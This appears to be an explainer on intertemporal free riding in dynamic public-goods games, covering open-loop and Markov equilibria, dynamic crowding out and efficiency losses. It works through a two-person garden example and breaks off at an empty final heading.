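# Intertemporal free riding in dynamic voluntary contribution games

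## What is a dynamic voluntary contribution game?

A dynamic voluntary contribution game is a model in economics and game theory in which several people contribute over many periods to something that benefits them all, and nobody can force anyone else to contribute. Jaakkola and Wagener (2020), in *All symmetric equilibria in differential games with public goods*, list climate policy, the harvesting of shared natural resources, joint ventures between firms and team members' effort on a common project as examples. Economists study these games largely because people may be tempted by intertemporal free riding, which means giving less now because a smaller total leads others to give more later. This temptation can arise when contributions accumulate and everyone can see the total.

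### One round

Ordinary free riding can occur even in a game played only once. Suppose three people have $10 each and can put any part of it into a common fund. Each dollar in the fund returns 50 cents to each of the three, including the giver, so the group gets $1.50 for every dollar contributed. If all three contribute everything, each leaves with $15. But a person who gives a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back, whatever the other two do. If one person keeps their $10 while the others give theirs, that person leaves with $20 and the other two leave with $10 each. Self-interested people who see this all keep their money and leave with $10 each.

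The same thing happens whenever the private return λ (what one person gains from one more unit in the fund) is below 1 and nλ is above 1, where n is the number of people. Nobody gives, although the group would do best if everybody did.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, Garrett Cullity (2025) sets out three conditions that tend to produce this problem. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others give, a contribution probably costs its giver more than it brings that giver, and one member's decision has little effect on how much the others contribute. The fund meets all three, but the last deserves the most attention because it can fail. Cullity quotes David Hume, who thought that two neighbours could manage to drain a shared meadow because each would see that the whole project would collapse if he failed to do his part. Hume thought that a thousand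 neighbours could not, because each would try to leave the burden to the rest.

Real people also give more than the basic theory predicts. *Public Goods*, Ledyard's (1993) survey of experiments, describes a version in which four students hold $5 each and the experimenter doubles whatever they put in and divides it equally among them. A dollar again returns 50 cents to its giver, so a purely self-interested student would give nothing. Total gifts usually come to between $8 and $12 out of a possible $20.

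### Letting contributions add up

Few public goods are like the one-round fund, which pays out once and then no longer exists. A public good is, roughly, one that everybody can use once it exists, and that one person can use without leaving less for others. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016) point out that nearly all economically important public goods take years to accumulate, yield benefits over a long time and need continued spending to maintain them. Long (2010), in *Dynamic Games in Public Economics*, distinguishes stock public goods, which people can accumulate, from flow public goods. A fireworks display is a flow public good because next year's display has to start from nothing.

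The stock is the total that people have contributed so far, less any decay, and everyone benefits from it. Next year's stock equals this year's stock, minus the share that wears out, plus everyone's new contributions. For example, if a library has 100 books and loses a tenth of them each year, and its three members each buy five, it will have 105 books the next year.

The models compare present and future benefits using a discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff next period and is at most 1. Suppose δ = 0.9 and a book costs a dollar and gives each reader five cents' worth of use every year forever. That stream is worth 0.05/(1 − 0.9), or 50 cents, to each reader today. The 50-cent return in the one-round fund can therefore also represent a stream of future benefits, and the free-rider problem is unchanged. But if a tenth of the stock wears out each year, the same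 book is worth only 0.05/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), about 26 cents, to each reader and 79 cents to the three together. Since this is less than the book's price, even three perfectly cooperative readers would not buy it.

People can also run down some stocks on purpose. A contribution is irreversible if nobody can take it back out. Battaglini and colleagues give bridges, roads and "social capital" as examples, and contrast them with the art collection of the Louvre, which France could in principle sell to private collectors, giving the proceeds to its citizens. Most things lie in between, as in their example of cobblestone roads that people dug up to build houses with the stones.

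The efficient path is the sequence of contributions that maximises the sum of everyone's discounted payoffs. Its shape depends on costs. In Dockner and Nishimura's *Private Investment of a Public Project*, each unit costs the same however much a person gives, while each addition to the stock is worth less than the one before. The group should then build the stock at once, up to the point where the yearly benefit of one more unit, summed over everyone, just covers interest and wear. After that, it should only replace what decays. In Georgiadis and Powell's *Lecture Notes on the Dynamic Provision of Public Goods* (2019), each extra unit of effort at a given time costs more than the last, so the efficient path spreads the work over time. Slow building can therefore be efficient or a sign of free riding, and only a comparison with the efficient path can show which.

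### Books and bridges

Some public projects, such as a library, are useful from the first contribution, while others, such as a bridge, are useless until they are finished. This difference strongly affects the outcome of these games because it influences whether a contribution today discourages or encourages later ones.

Contributions are substitutes across time when a contribution today lowers what others give later. For example, three library members might each be willing to pay for the first 100 books if nobody else bought any, but value each additional book at less than its price. If one member buys 40 books this year, only 60 of the first 100 are left to buy, so the others have less reason to contribute. People can free ride even when they would contribute if nobody else did. Cullity gives the example of a person who would join a vigilante group if there were no police, but would avoid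 paying for an existing police force.

Now suppose that a bridge takes 30 units of work and that each of three villagers would gain 12 from having it. The village would gain 36 in total, so the bridge is worth building, but no villager would build it alone. Once 20 units are done, a single villager would gain from doing the remaining 10. Contributions are then complements across time, because an early contribution brings the project closer to the stage where finishing is worthwhile and so raises what others give later. Georgiadis and Powell attribute this effect to timing. Agents put in effort now but collect the reward only on completion, so their incentives strengthen as the end comes nearer. Free riding persists, since with 10 units left each villager would still rather that one of the other two did them. In Georgiadis and Powell's model, every agent works less at every stage than is efficient,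 and the project finishes late.

Many projects provide both kinds of benefit. A railway that opens station by station becomes a little more valuable with each stretch of track and much more valuable when it reaches the city. A model of such a project needs a private return (λ) for each unit added along the way. It also needs a completion point (X*), the total at which the project is finished and further contributions add nothing, and a benefit jump (b), the extra benefit each person receives at completion.

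### What people can respond to

Whether one person's gift can change another's also depends on what the other can or will react to. In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan of action, and an equilibrium is a set of plans in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

The simplest plan is a schedule. Each person decides at the start how much to give each year and sticks to it. Economists call the result an open-loop equilibrium. Dockner and Nishimura use it for people who know only their own contributions and never see the total. Since nobody can react to others' gifts, giving today has no effect on what others give tomorrow, and the reasoning of the one-round fund applies every year. In Dockner and Nishimura's model, a unit costs each member more than the benefit they get from it, so everyone gives nothing.

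A person who can see the stock may instead follow a rule that ties the gift to the stock's current size. For example, she might buy ten books if the shelf holds fewer than 50 and two otherwise. This is a Markov strategy, which Maskin and Tirole (2001) define in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* as one that depends only on past events that still affect payoffs. In the library, the number of books on the shelf matters, but not who bought them. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, contributions depend only on the current stock and are best replies at every stock, including stocks the group never expected to reach. Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction partly because it is simple and partly because it makes players ignore past events that no longer affect payoffs.

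Under a stock rule, what a person gives today changes what others give tomorrow, because their contributions depend on the stock. In the fund with a private return of 0.5 and δ = 0.9, suppose the other two together give 40 cents less next year for every extra dollar in the stock, and change nothing after that. A dollar given today then brings its giver 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.4), or 32 cents, instead of 50. This fall in others' later contributions is called dynamic crowding out, and it adds to the ordinary free-rider problem. If the other two responded by giving more, the dollar would bring its giver more than 50 cents, but they would have to add about $1.11 between them for the giver to break even.

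People can also react to conduct. A rule such as "I will give as long as everyone has given their share so far" depends on what people did, so it can prescribe different behaviour after two histories that led to the same stock. The harshest such rule is the grim strategy, under which people keep to the agreed contributions until someone departs from them, then never contribute again. If each of the three people puts a dollar a year into the fund indefinitely, each gains $1.50 a year at a cost of $1, and the net 50 cents a year is worth $5 at δ = 0.9. A person who skips a year collects $1 from the other two's gifts and nothing afterwards, so giving is much the better choice. The threat is believable because once the others have stopped, a lone dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who gives it. Battaglini and colleagues note that carrot-and-stick strategies of this kind could in principle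 overcome both the ordinary free-rider problem and its dynamic version.

Stock rules do not always do harm, and they are not always distinct from rules about conduct. When the stock grows in a perfectly predictable way, players can tell from its size alone whether everyone has kept to the plan, so a stock rule can include a punishment for deviating. Georgiadis and Powell exclude this possibility by allowing only smooth rules, arguing that it would disappear if progress were at all random. Jaakkola and Wagener study it instead. In their climate model, countries emit freely until carbon in the air reaches a target level and then cut sharply. If one country pollutes past the target, the others do not clean up after it, which deters it from doing so. Every such equilibrium is at least as good for all the countries as the smooth one that most earlier work studied.

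Dockner and Nishimura construct a smooth stock rule under which the stock can settle at the efficient level. Each person's gift rises with the stock by just enough to compensate the others for what they lose on their own gifts. Because this compensation is exact, everyone is indifferent about how much to give. No one gains by deviating, so the rule is an equilibrium, but the incentive to follow it is weak.

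### A curse and a blessing

Time could therefore raise or lower contributions. It discourages giving today because people can rely on others to give later. But it also lets people make their later gifts conditional on what others have already done, which Hume's two neighbours could count on, unlike the three strangers with a single envelope each. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers*, call time "both a curse and a blessing" for similar reasons, adding that it gives people a chance to learn whether a goal is within reach before they waste effort on it.

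The early theory tended to be pessimistic. Fershtman and Nitzan (1991), in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, found that free riding gets worse when people can condition their contributions on the total they observe. Marx and Matthews (2000) then showed that patient people who give gradually can come close to the efficient outcome. Battaglini and Palfrey conclude from the work since then that free riding over time usually makes projects finish later than they should. That holds when group members know one another's costs and benefits. Battaglini and Palfrey find that when each person's cost of taking part is private, the others cannot tell a procrastinator from someone who will never join, and the effort may stall for good.

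## Why does giving today lead others to give less tomorrow?

In Fershtman and Nitzan's 1991 model, people give less when the stock is larger because they gain less by adding to it, not to punish or reward anyone. A two-person example shows where dynamic crowding out enters and how large it is.

### The model

Suppose Ana and Ben are improving a shared garden. The stock G measures how much improvement the garden holds. Time runs continuously, so both can adjust their effort at any moment, and economists call such a game a differential game. A tenth of the stock wears out each year, so it changes at the rate

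dG/dt = Ana's effort + Ben's effort − 0.1G.

For example, with a stock of 5 and an effort of 1 each, the garden gains 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 units a year.

Each of them gets a benefit of 0.6G − 0.03G² a year from the garden, where G is its stock. One more unit adds 0.6 − 0.06G a year, which is 0.60 when the garden is bare, 0.30 at a stock of 5 and zero at a stock of 10. Effort u costs u²/2 a year, so its marginal cost is u, and the same work costs more when it is done faster. A year at effort 2 costs 2, while two years at effort 1 cost 1 in total. Both people discount the future at 10% a year, which makes the discount factor δ about 0.9.

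Fershtman and Nitzan's model has these ingredients for any number of people. Economists call it linear-quadratic because the stock changes in proportion to effort and decay, while benefits and costs involve squares. They like this form because they can solve it exactly, and they have also used it to study cross-border pollution and firms' investment in production capacity (Huang 2019, *Applications of the differential game framework with the linear-quadratic form*).

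Ana's decision depends only on p, the value to her today of one more unit in the stock, including everything it will bring her later. An extra unit of effort costs her u and adds a unit worth p, so she works up to the point where u = p. This is true whether Ben follows a fixed schedule or reacts to the garden, but his behaviour affects her decision by changing p.

### When both follow fixed schedules

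Suppose first that Ana and Ben each choose a schedule of effort for all future dates and keep to it. This gives the open-loop equilibrium. If Ana adds an extra unit to the garden, Ben's effort does not change. The unit wears out at 10% a year and Ana discounts its benefits at another 10%, so p behaves like the price of an asset that must earn 20% a year. The year's benefit plus any rise in p has to equal 0.2p, which gives

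dp/dt = 0.2p − (0.6 − 0.06G).

The stock eventually reaches a steady state, where the two efforts together just replace what wears out, so 2u = 0.1G, or u = 0.05G. The value p is also constant there, so p = (0.6 − 0.06G)/0.2 = 3 − 0.3G. Since u = p, we have 0.05G = 3 − 0.3G, which gives a stock of 8.57 and an effort of 0.43 per person.

To find Ana and Ben's initial effort, suppose that the gap between the stock and 8.57 closes at a constant proportional rate m. Putting this into the equations for G and p gives m² + 0.1m = 0.14, so m is about 0.3275. In a bare garden the gap is 8.57, so the stock first grows by 0.3275 × 8.57 = 2.81 a year. Ana and Ben each provide half of that, an effort of 1.40.

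### When both watch the stock

Now suppose that both can see the garden and choose their effort according to its current state. If Ben's effort falls by k for every extra unit in the stock, an extra unit from Ana loses value for a third reason. Besides wear and discounting, Ben's lower effort takes k units a year out of the garden for every extra unit still in it. The equation for p becomes

dp/dt = (0.2 + k)p − (0.6 − 0.06G).

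Dynamic crowding out enters the equation through k. Jaakkola and Wagener derive a more general version, in which the reactions of all the other players appear in place of k.

The remaining step is to find a rule that is the best reply to itself. Try u = a − kG for both people. Since u = p, the value p must follow the same line, so it changes at −k times the rate at which the stock grows:

dp/dt = −k(2a − 2kG − 0.1G).

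The two expressions for dp/dt have to agree at every stock. Matching the parts that multiply G gives 3k² + 0.3k = 0.06, so k = 0.1. (The equation also has a root at k = −0.2, but then both people would work harder as the garden improved and a large stock would grow without limit.) Matching the parts without G gives a(0.2 + 3k) = 0.6, so a = 1.2. The linear Markov perfect equilibrium is therefore

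u = 1.2 − 0.1G.

Effort in a bare garden is 1.20, and the stock stops growing where 2(1.2 − 0.1G) = 0.1G, which is at 8.00.

| | Fixed schedules | Rule based on the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's effort at the start | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Stock after five years | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Stock in the long run | 8.57 | 8.00 |
| Each person's discounted payoff | 22.2 | 21.6 |

Both stocks are below the level that would be best for the pair, about 9.23. The shortfall is larger when people watch the stock, as Fershtman and Nitzan found, though here watching it lowers each person's payoff by only about 3%.

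### What the 0.1 means

At the long-run stock of 8, one more unit would bring Ana 0.12 a year. If Ben's effort never changed, that unit would be worth 0.12/0.2 = 0.60 to her, and she would raise her effort above its actual 0.40. But Ben cuts his effort by 0.1 a year for each extra unit, so the unit is worth only 0.12/0.3 = 0.40. This dynamic crowding out reduces the value of Ana's gift just as a second 10% rate of decay would. If she gives one extra unit and otherwise keeps to her planned efforts, Ben eventually gives half a unit less in total, and the other half wears out.

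Ben gives less because each improvement adds less benefit when the garden is already in better shape, whoever improved it. If every unit were worth 0.6 a year regardless of the garden's condition, the same calculation would give k = 0. Ana and Ben would each work at a constant effort of 3, whether they followed schedules or watched the stock. They would still free ride in the ordinary way, since neither would count the other's benefit, but under the linear rule neither's work would crowd out the other's.

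Falling effort alone is no evidence of crowding out, because effort also falls under fixed schedules. It drops from 1.40 to 0.43, or by about 0.114 for each unit the stock gains, which is slightly more than under the Markov rule. Someone who plotted effort against the stock could easily mistake the schedules for a reaction to the stock. To tell the two apart, they would have to see what Ben does after Ana unexpectedly gives more. Under the Markov rule he cuts back, but if he follows a schedule he keeps to it.

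Crowding out matters more in larger groups. With ten people who each have Ana's benefits and costs, each person cuts their effort by only about 0.05 a year in response to an extra unit, but the nine others together cut theirs by about 0.44. Each person's effort in a bare garden is then about a quarter below the level with fixed schedules, compared with about a seventh below for two people. The garden still ends up better than with two people, at about 9.0, but fixed schedules would bring it to about 9.7.

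### Curved rules

Fershtman and Nitzan's conclusion depends on the linear rule, and the same game has other Markov perfect equilibria. Wirl (1996) allowed nonlinear rules in their model. Dockner and Nishimura report that the equilibria Wirl found are better for everyone than the linear one. Some of them lead to more of the public good than the open-loop equilibrium.

The garden shows how this is possible. At any steady state, each person's effort has to equal 0.05G, and it also has to equal the value of one more unit, so

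0.05G × (0.2 + k) = 0.6 − 0.06G,

where k now measures how strongly the other person cuts back near that particular stock. A k of 0.1 gives the linear rule's long-run stock of 8, and a k of 0 gives 8.57, the same as with fixed schedules. If k is negative, each person gives slightly more when the garden is slightly better, and the long-run stock can be higher still. A stock of 8.8, for instance, requires each person to add about 0.036 a year for every extra unit. The limit is about 8.89, because beyond that point the two people's extra efforts would outweigh the extra wear, and the stock would not come to rest.

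Contributions are then complements across time near the steady state, although the payoffs have not changed. Ana and Ben each keep contributing partly because the other would contribute less if the garden got worse. Neither needs to remember what the other did, since each can decide based on the garden's current condition.

The improvement is smaller than you might expect from the long-run stock. Under the curved rule that leads to 8.8, effort in a bare garden is still only about 1.20. As the stock grows, effort falls almost exactly as it does under the linear rule, levels off at a stock of about 8.55, and then rises very slightly. The stock takes more than twenty years to pass 8.57, and by then discounting has made the difference nearly worthless. Each person's payoff, measured from the start, is about 21.7, compared with 21.6 under the linear rule and 22.2 under fixed schedules. So a Markov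 equilibrium can have a larger long-run stock than the open-loop equilibrium and still be worse for people who start with a bare garden.

The curved rule also fails at high stocks. If the stock ever passed about 8.98, both people would keep giving more as the garden improved, and the stock would grow without limit. The rule can therefore be an equilibrium only if the stock stays below that level. Jaakkola and Wagener point out the same problem in much of the early work on curved rules, where almost all the equilibria cover only part of the possible range of stocks. If a player can push the stock out of that range, the player's payoff from doing so depends on what happens next, so the model has to specify it. The linear rule does not have this problem in the garden, since it leads back to 8 from any stock the two people could plausibly reach.

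Economists studying one-round public goods games had sometimes assumed that each person has a belief about how others would respond to a larger gift, even though nobody can respond in a game with one round. Itaya and Shimomura (2001), in *A Dynamic Conjectural Variations Model in the Private Provision of Public Goods*, used curved rules to show that such beliefs can represent people's reactions at the steady state of a dynamic game. They found that uncountably many beliefs are then possible, including the belief that others will match an increase, provided that the model restricts the range of the stock. A one-round model with an assumed response can thus serve as shorthand for a long game, but the long game does not determine which response to assume.

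Costs also matter. In Dockner and Nishimura's model, where fixed schedules lead to no contributions, others' reactions can only help. Under their compensating rule, people give more when the stock is larger. In their example, this rule can support the efficient stock only if people are patient enough. Suppose the group's total benefit is the square root of the stock and a tenth of the stock wears out each year. At a 10% interest rate, the rule works for two people but not for three. With five people, the interest rate would have to be below about 3.3%.

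The formulas also imply that the efficient stock is unstable under this rule. If the stock is slightly below the efficient level, everyone gives slightly less, and the gap grows each year at the rate of interest. A group that starts at the efficient stock stays there, but it would not return after a bad year, and a group that starts below it would not generally reach it. So the result shows that efficient provision is consistent with self-interest, but gives little reason to expect it.

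### Threats judged by long-run averages

People could respond to what others did as well as to the size of the stock. In *A folk theorem for dynamic games*, Gaitsgory and Nitzan (1994) showed that when players can do this and judge a path by its average payoff over the very long run, every individually rational payoff is possible in equilibrium. A payoff is individually rational if it gives each player at least as much as that player could secure when the others tried to keep that player's payoff as low as possible. Results of this kind are called folk theorems.

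Suppose the worst Ben can do in the garden is stop working. Ana's best long-run response would be to keep the stock at about 8.57 by herself, which would give her 2.57 a year. If they shared the work equally, they could keep the stock at 9.6 and get 2.88 a year each. The linear Markov rule gives them 2.80 each. The folk theorem covers all these outcomes, along with unequal arrangements in which Ana does most of the work but still gets at least 2.57.

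The proof relies on the threat that if Ben stops working, Ana can retaliate for long enough to cancel what he gained. A temporary gain adds nothing to a long-run average, so Ben cannot benefit by cheating first and being punished later. Dockner and Nishimura note that Gaitsgory and Nitzan use such strategies to support the provision that is best for the group.

Long-run averages leave out much of the harm done by intertemporal free riding. A group that took fifty years to build the garden would have the same average as one that built it in five, so the theorem does not distinguish between them. It also assumes that people do not discount, whereas Ana and Ben discount at 10% a year, so a threat has to outweigh gains that come sooner. Since the theorem allows so many outcomes, it cannot be used to predict which one a group will reach. It does show that Fershtman and Nitzan's pessimistic conclusion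 comes from letting people respond only to the stock, and would not follow for very patient people who can also respond to one another's conduct.

### What later versions keep

Later work has mostly relaxed one assumption at a time. Fujiwara and Matsueda (2009) dropped the assumption that contributions add up one for one and used a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function, which allows any fixed degree of substitution between contributions. They found that the long-run stock was still highest under cooperation, lower in the open-loop equilibrium and lowest in the Markov equilibrium.

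Uncertainty does not necessarily overturn the result either. *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods with uncertainty* (Wang and Ewald, 2010) adds random shocks to the stock. When the size of the shocks depends on the current stock, people in principle follow the same type of rule as under certainty. *Continuous-Time Public Good Contribution under Uncertainty* (2015) drops the linear-quadratic form and models people who divide their wealth between private consumption and a public good that they cannot sell back. In a symmetric case with standard assumptions about preferences and risk, uncertainty and irreversibility need not change the degree of free riding. But people in that model commit to plans and do not react when others depart from theirs, so it omits the crowding out in Ana and Ben's Markov rule.

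Kwon (2019), in *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty*, kept rules based on the stock but dropped the rising cost of effort, which is the usual reason for a cooperating group to build slowly. Kwon still found an equilibrium in which players contribute gradually. Slow giving in such a game comes from how the players respond to one another, whereas Ana and Ben would build their garden gradually even if they cooperated perfectly.

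The other major simplification in the basic model is that people have no budget to manage, although effort has a cost. Huang let each person earn income over time and divide it between private consumption and the public good. The game still has one stable linear equilibrium and infinitely many curved ones, so the problem of choosing among them remains.

In Marsiliani and Renström's *Privately Provided Public Goods in a Dynamic Economy*, people can save private wealth, but they pay for the public good afresh at each moment. If one person becomes richer, the others expect that person to contribute more, so they spend more on themselves and contribute less. Everyone then has a reason to save less than they would if everyone's plans were fixed in advance, and in the long run the group is poorer and provides less of the public good.

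People with fixed plans provide more of the public good than people who react to one another, provided that people spend more on themselves as they become richer. Marsiliani and Renström find that the order would reverse if people spent less on themselves as they became richer. That seems unlikely for private consumption as a whole, but it shows that crowding out depends on people's preferences as well as their ability to observe one another.

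Adding people can also reduce total provision, whereas in the garden ten people end up with more than two. In one of Marsiliani and Renström's examples, total provision rises with the number of people only up to (1 − α)/α, where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. If that share is a fifth, provision is highest with four people and falls as more join. Each additional person contributes, but also gives everybody more reason to save less. With fixed plans, a larger group would always provide more in total, as long as people want more of the public good when they are richer.

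Most of these models assume that people are alike. *Networked Digital Public Goods Games with Heterogeneous Players and Convex Costs* (2025) points out that dynamic studies generally give everyone the same benefits and costs and ignore who is connected to whom. Marsiliani and Renström allow unequal starting wealth, but in their model wealth converges and everyone contributes the same amount in the long run. Lasting differences could considerably change the amount of crowding out. For example, if Ben had no interest in the garden, he would never work on it, so Ana's work could not lead him to do less.

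## Is falling effort itself inefficient?

Falling effort is not itself inefficient, since Ana and Ben's effort would fall as the garden improved even if they ran it purely for their joint benefit. It would fall more steeply than it does when each looks after their own interest, because the first improvements are worth the most and the efficient pair would hurry to make them. The equilibrium is inefficient because both work too little at every stage.

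### The efficient path for two people

Suppose a planner chooses both efforts to maximise the sum of the two discounted payoffs. Let P be the value to the pair of one more unit in the stock. Another unit of effort costs u, so the planner sets u = P for each person. The unit benefits two people, so P follows

dP/dt = 0.2P − 2(0.6 − 0.06G).

This equation differs in two ways from the one for Ana's own p when both people watch the stock. The benefit counts twice, and the reaction k no longer adds to the 0.2, because a planner who controls both efforts expects no reaction.

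Try u = a − kG again. Matching the parts that multiply G gives 2k² + 0.3k = 0.12, so k is about 0.181. The other parts give a(0.2 + 2k) = 1.2, so a is about 2.13. Efficient effort is therefore roughly

u = 2.13 − 0.18G.

Under the efficient plan, each person's effort starts at 2.13 when the garden is bare and falls to 0.46 as the stock settles at 9.23. That is a 78% drop, compared with 67% under the linear Markov rule, where effort falls from 1.20 to 0.40. Effort falls by a larger percentage for the pair that does not free ride, so a steep decline is not a reliable sign of free riding.

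| | Efficient path | Fixed schedules | Linear stock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people: effort at the start | 2.13 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Two people: effort in the long run | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Two people: stock after five years | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Two people: stock in the long run | 9.23 | 8.57 | 8.00 |
| Two people: payoff per person | 22.8 | 22.2 | 21.6 |
| Ten people: effort at the start | 2.40 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
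| Ten people: payoff per person | 28.7 | 27.7 | 26.9 |

### Three gaps

Under the linear rule, effort is too low at any stock. With the garden at 5, Ana and Ben each work 0.70 when they should work 1.23. The garden therefore improves too slowly, taking 4.6 years instead of 2.3 to reach a stock of 6. It also stops improving at a stock of 8.00 instead of 9.23.

Low effort produces both the slow approach and the low steady state, but a group can approach slowly without ending at a low steady state. Suppose nothing in the garden ever wore out. A finished garden would then need no work, and the last bit of improvement would cost almost nothing, since the marginal cost of effort u is u. Ana and Ben would each keep adding a little as long as one more unit had any value to them. The stock would approach 10, where another unit is worth nothing to anybody, and the planner would take it to 10 as well.

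Only the speed would differ. Initial effort would be 2.21 on the efficient path, 1.50 with fixed schedules and 1.26 under the linear rule, and the garden would reach a stock of 9 after 5.2, 7.7 and 9.2 years. Payoffs would be 24.5, 24.1 and 23.7 per person. Someone who saw only the finished garden would find nothing wrong with it. (This depends on the last bit of effort being nearly free. If every unit cost at least some minimum amount, each person would stop once their own benefit no longer covered it, and the long-run stocks would differ again.)

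The long-run level of the public good can also exceed the efficient level. *Markov-Perfect Equilibria in Differential Games* (Jaakkola and Wagener, 2026) models five identical major powers that emit carbon, so the public good is a low carbon stock. In its calibration, the efficient long-run stock is 1.0 trillion tonnes. From a starting stock of 0.5 trillion, the best equilibrium for the countries stabilises at about 0.61 trillion. But they get there in 13 years by emitting too much, and then cut emissions abruptly. Judged only by its long-run stock, this path would look better than the efficient one.

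More contributors do not always help either. In the garden, going from two people to ten narrows the gap between the long-run stocks from 1.23 to 0.93. *A Dynamic Analysis of Climate Change Mitigation with Endogenous Number of Contributors* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2019) also uses quadratic costs and a linear stock rule, and finds that an extra contributor to pollution control can raise the long-run stock of pollution. This happens when people have little to consume. Giving some of it up then hurts more, so each contributor cuts their own effort sharply in response to the others' efforts. The one-round version of the model does not produce this result.

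### Why effort falls short

Ana holds back because she ignores what her work is worth to Ben and because she expects Ben to do less when the garden is better. Fershtman and Nitzan, in *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods*, describe the second reason as a chance to free ride on future contributions as well as current ones. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2012), in *The Free Rider Problem: a Dynamic Analysis*, find that an individual differs from a planner in much the same two ways in a model where people divide income between private consumption and a durable public good.

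Fixed schedules separate the two causes of the shortfall, because people who follow them still ignore each other's benefit but expect no reaction. With two people, initial effort is 2.13 on the efficient path, 1.40 with schedules and 1.20 under the linear rule. So ignoring the other person's benefit accounts for 0.73 of the 0.93 shortfall, and expecting a reaction accounts for 0.20. With ten people, the first cause accounts for about nine tenths of the shortfall in initial effort. The loss in the long-run stock for two people is split much more evenly, with 0.66 from the first cause and 0.57 from the second.

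These shares depend on which cause you remove first. Suppose a sponsor paid Ana and Ben each an amount equal to the other's benefit from the garden, while both kept watching the stock. Each would then care about the joint benefit but still expect the other to react. Initial effort would be 1.80, so the expected reaction would account for 0.34 of the shortfall instead of 0.20.

The payoffs are even more sensitive to the order of the remedies. If the sponsor's remedy came first, each person's payoff, not counting the sponsor's money, would rise from 21.6 to 22.6, and fixed schedules would then add only about 0.15. If Ana and Ben adopted fixed schedules first, that would add about 0.6. The loss grows roughly with the square of the shortfall, so either remedy recovers more when it comes first. The share of the loss due to dynamic crowding out therefore has no single correct value and ranges from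 about an eighth to slightly more than half, depending on the order.

The expected reaction has the same effect as discounting the future more heavily. Under the linear rule, Ana and Ben follow exactly the path they would follow with fixed schedules if they discounted the future at 20% a year instead of 10%. Ten people using the linear rule act as they would with fixed schedules and a discount rate of about 54%. *Comparing Open-Loop with Markov Equilibria in a Class of Differential Games* proves a general version of this equivalence for a class of games in which people's rules are linear in the stock.

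In Jaakkola and Wagener's climate model, the extra impatience is slight. Their calibration implies that the reactions of the four other countries add about 0.12 percentage points to a discount rate of 1.5%. The long-run carbon stock is about 3.6 trillion tonnes with fixed schedules and 3.7 trillion under the linear rule, while the efficient level is 1.0 trillion. Nearly all of the excess over the efficient level comes from countries ignoring the harm they do to one another.

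Because there are two causes, a remedy for one can leave the other in place. *Achieving Efficiency in Dynamic Contribution Games* (Cvitanić and Georgiadis, 2016) studies a project that pays only on completion. Its scheme in effect gives each member the project's whole payoff, so members no longer ignore the benefits to others. It also charges them payments that increase as the work advances, to correct the timing of effort. On such a project an early contribution encourages later ones, so members do too much of their work early, whereas Ana and Ben hold back to avoid discouraging each other. The paper compares its scheme with the vesting arrangements that keep a start-up's founders from working hard at first and then leaving with their shares.

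### How much the group loses

Free riding lowers Ana's and Ben's payoffs by about 1.2 each, or 5% of the efficient payoff of 22.8. In a group of ten, each person loses 1.8, or 6%, although each starts at less than a quarter of the efficient effort. Their combined effort still brings the garden to a stock of about 6 in two years.

The efficient pair are worse off at first, because in a bare garden their effort lowers each one's payoff by 2.28 a year instead of 0.72. They move ahead after a little more than a year. Their lead peaks at about 0.42 a year around the third year, when they have a garden of nearly 7 and the equilibrium pair have one of less than 5. The lead then shrinks to less than 0.08 a year as the equilibrium pair catch up. Discounting gives later years less weight, so about 70% of the total loss arises within the first ten years.

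The loss is small in the long run because the benefits level off. A garden of 8 gives each person 2.88 a year, and no garden can give more than 3. The 1.23 units missing in equilibrium are the least valuable, and the equilibrium pair also save a little on upkeep.

In the version of the garden where every unit is worth 0.6 a year to each person, Ana and Ben each work at a constant effort of 3, while the efficient effort would be a constant 6. They would each get 135 instead of 180, a loss of 25%. With ten people, each would get 855 instead of 4,500. The loss is far larger here than in the garden where effort falls by two thirds, even though effort here does not fall.

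The climate model also shows large losses. Jaakkola and Wagener measure each equilibrium by the share of the possible gain it achieves over a world that ignores the harm from carbon. The linear equilibrium achieves slightly more than half, and the best Markov equilibria achieve between 80% and 100%. Measured in a similar way against a bare garden, Ana and Ben's linear rule achieves 95%. Ana and Ben stop adding to the garden when there is little left to gain, but the countries stop cutting emissions while the harm from another tonne is still high, because in the climate model that harm rises with the amount of carbon already in the air.

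### When spreading the work is wasteful

The efficient path for the garden is gradual only because fast work costs more. If each unit cost 1 at any speed, as in Dockner and Nishimura's model, Ana and Ben should build the garden up at once to a stock of 8.33. At that stock, the yearly benefit to both of another unit, 1.2 − 0.12G, just covers the 0.2 a year that interest and wear cost them. If the garden were already above that stock, they should give nothing and let it wear down. Starting from a bare garden, each would get 20.8. Building the same garden at an even pace over five years would give each 17.8, about 15% less.

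With the original rising costs, the efficient pair also take five years to reach a stock of 8.3, so this delay is efficient under that cost function but entirely wasteful under the other.

With constant unit costs, a limit on what people can give at one time makes building take longer, but the group should still give as much as it can while it builds. In the model of Battaglini and colleagues, the planner invests the group's whole income every period until the stock reaches the efficient level, and from then on only replaces what wears out. Contributions on this efficient path therefore stay at the maximum and then fall at once to the cost of upkeep.

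Rouillon (2017), in *Dynamic contribution to a Public Good with Constant Returns to Scale Technology*, applies constant unit costs to a project that is worth nothing until it is complete. There is a limit on how fast each member can work, and the efficient group works at that limit until it finishes. Suppose three people would each gain 12 from completion, a unit of work costs 1, each person can do one unit a year and the interest rate is 10%. With six units left, the efficient group finishes in two years. In the equilibrium Rouillon derives, each person starts at 0.3 units a year and speeds up, and the work takes 4.6 years. The equilibrium group would never start a project of more than 12 units, while the efficient group would take on projects of up to about 23.7 units.

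When marginal cost rises with effort, an efficient group spreads the work over time. Georgiadis and Powell show that, for a project with a fixed amount of work, it equalises the present value of marginal cost across all dates, so that moving a unit of work from one date to another would save nothing. Efficient effort on such a project rises over time. In the garden, efficient effort falls because each unit yields benefits as soon as it is in place, and the early units yield the most.

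### A test for an observer

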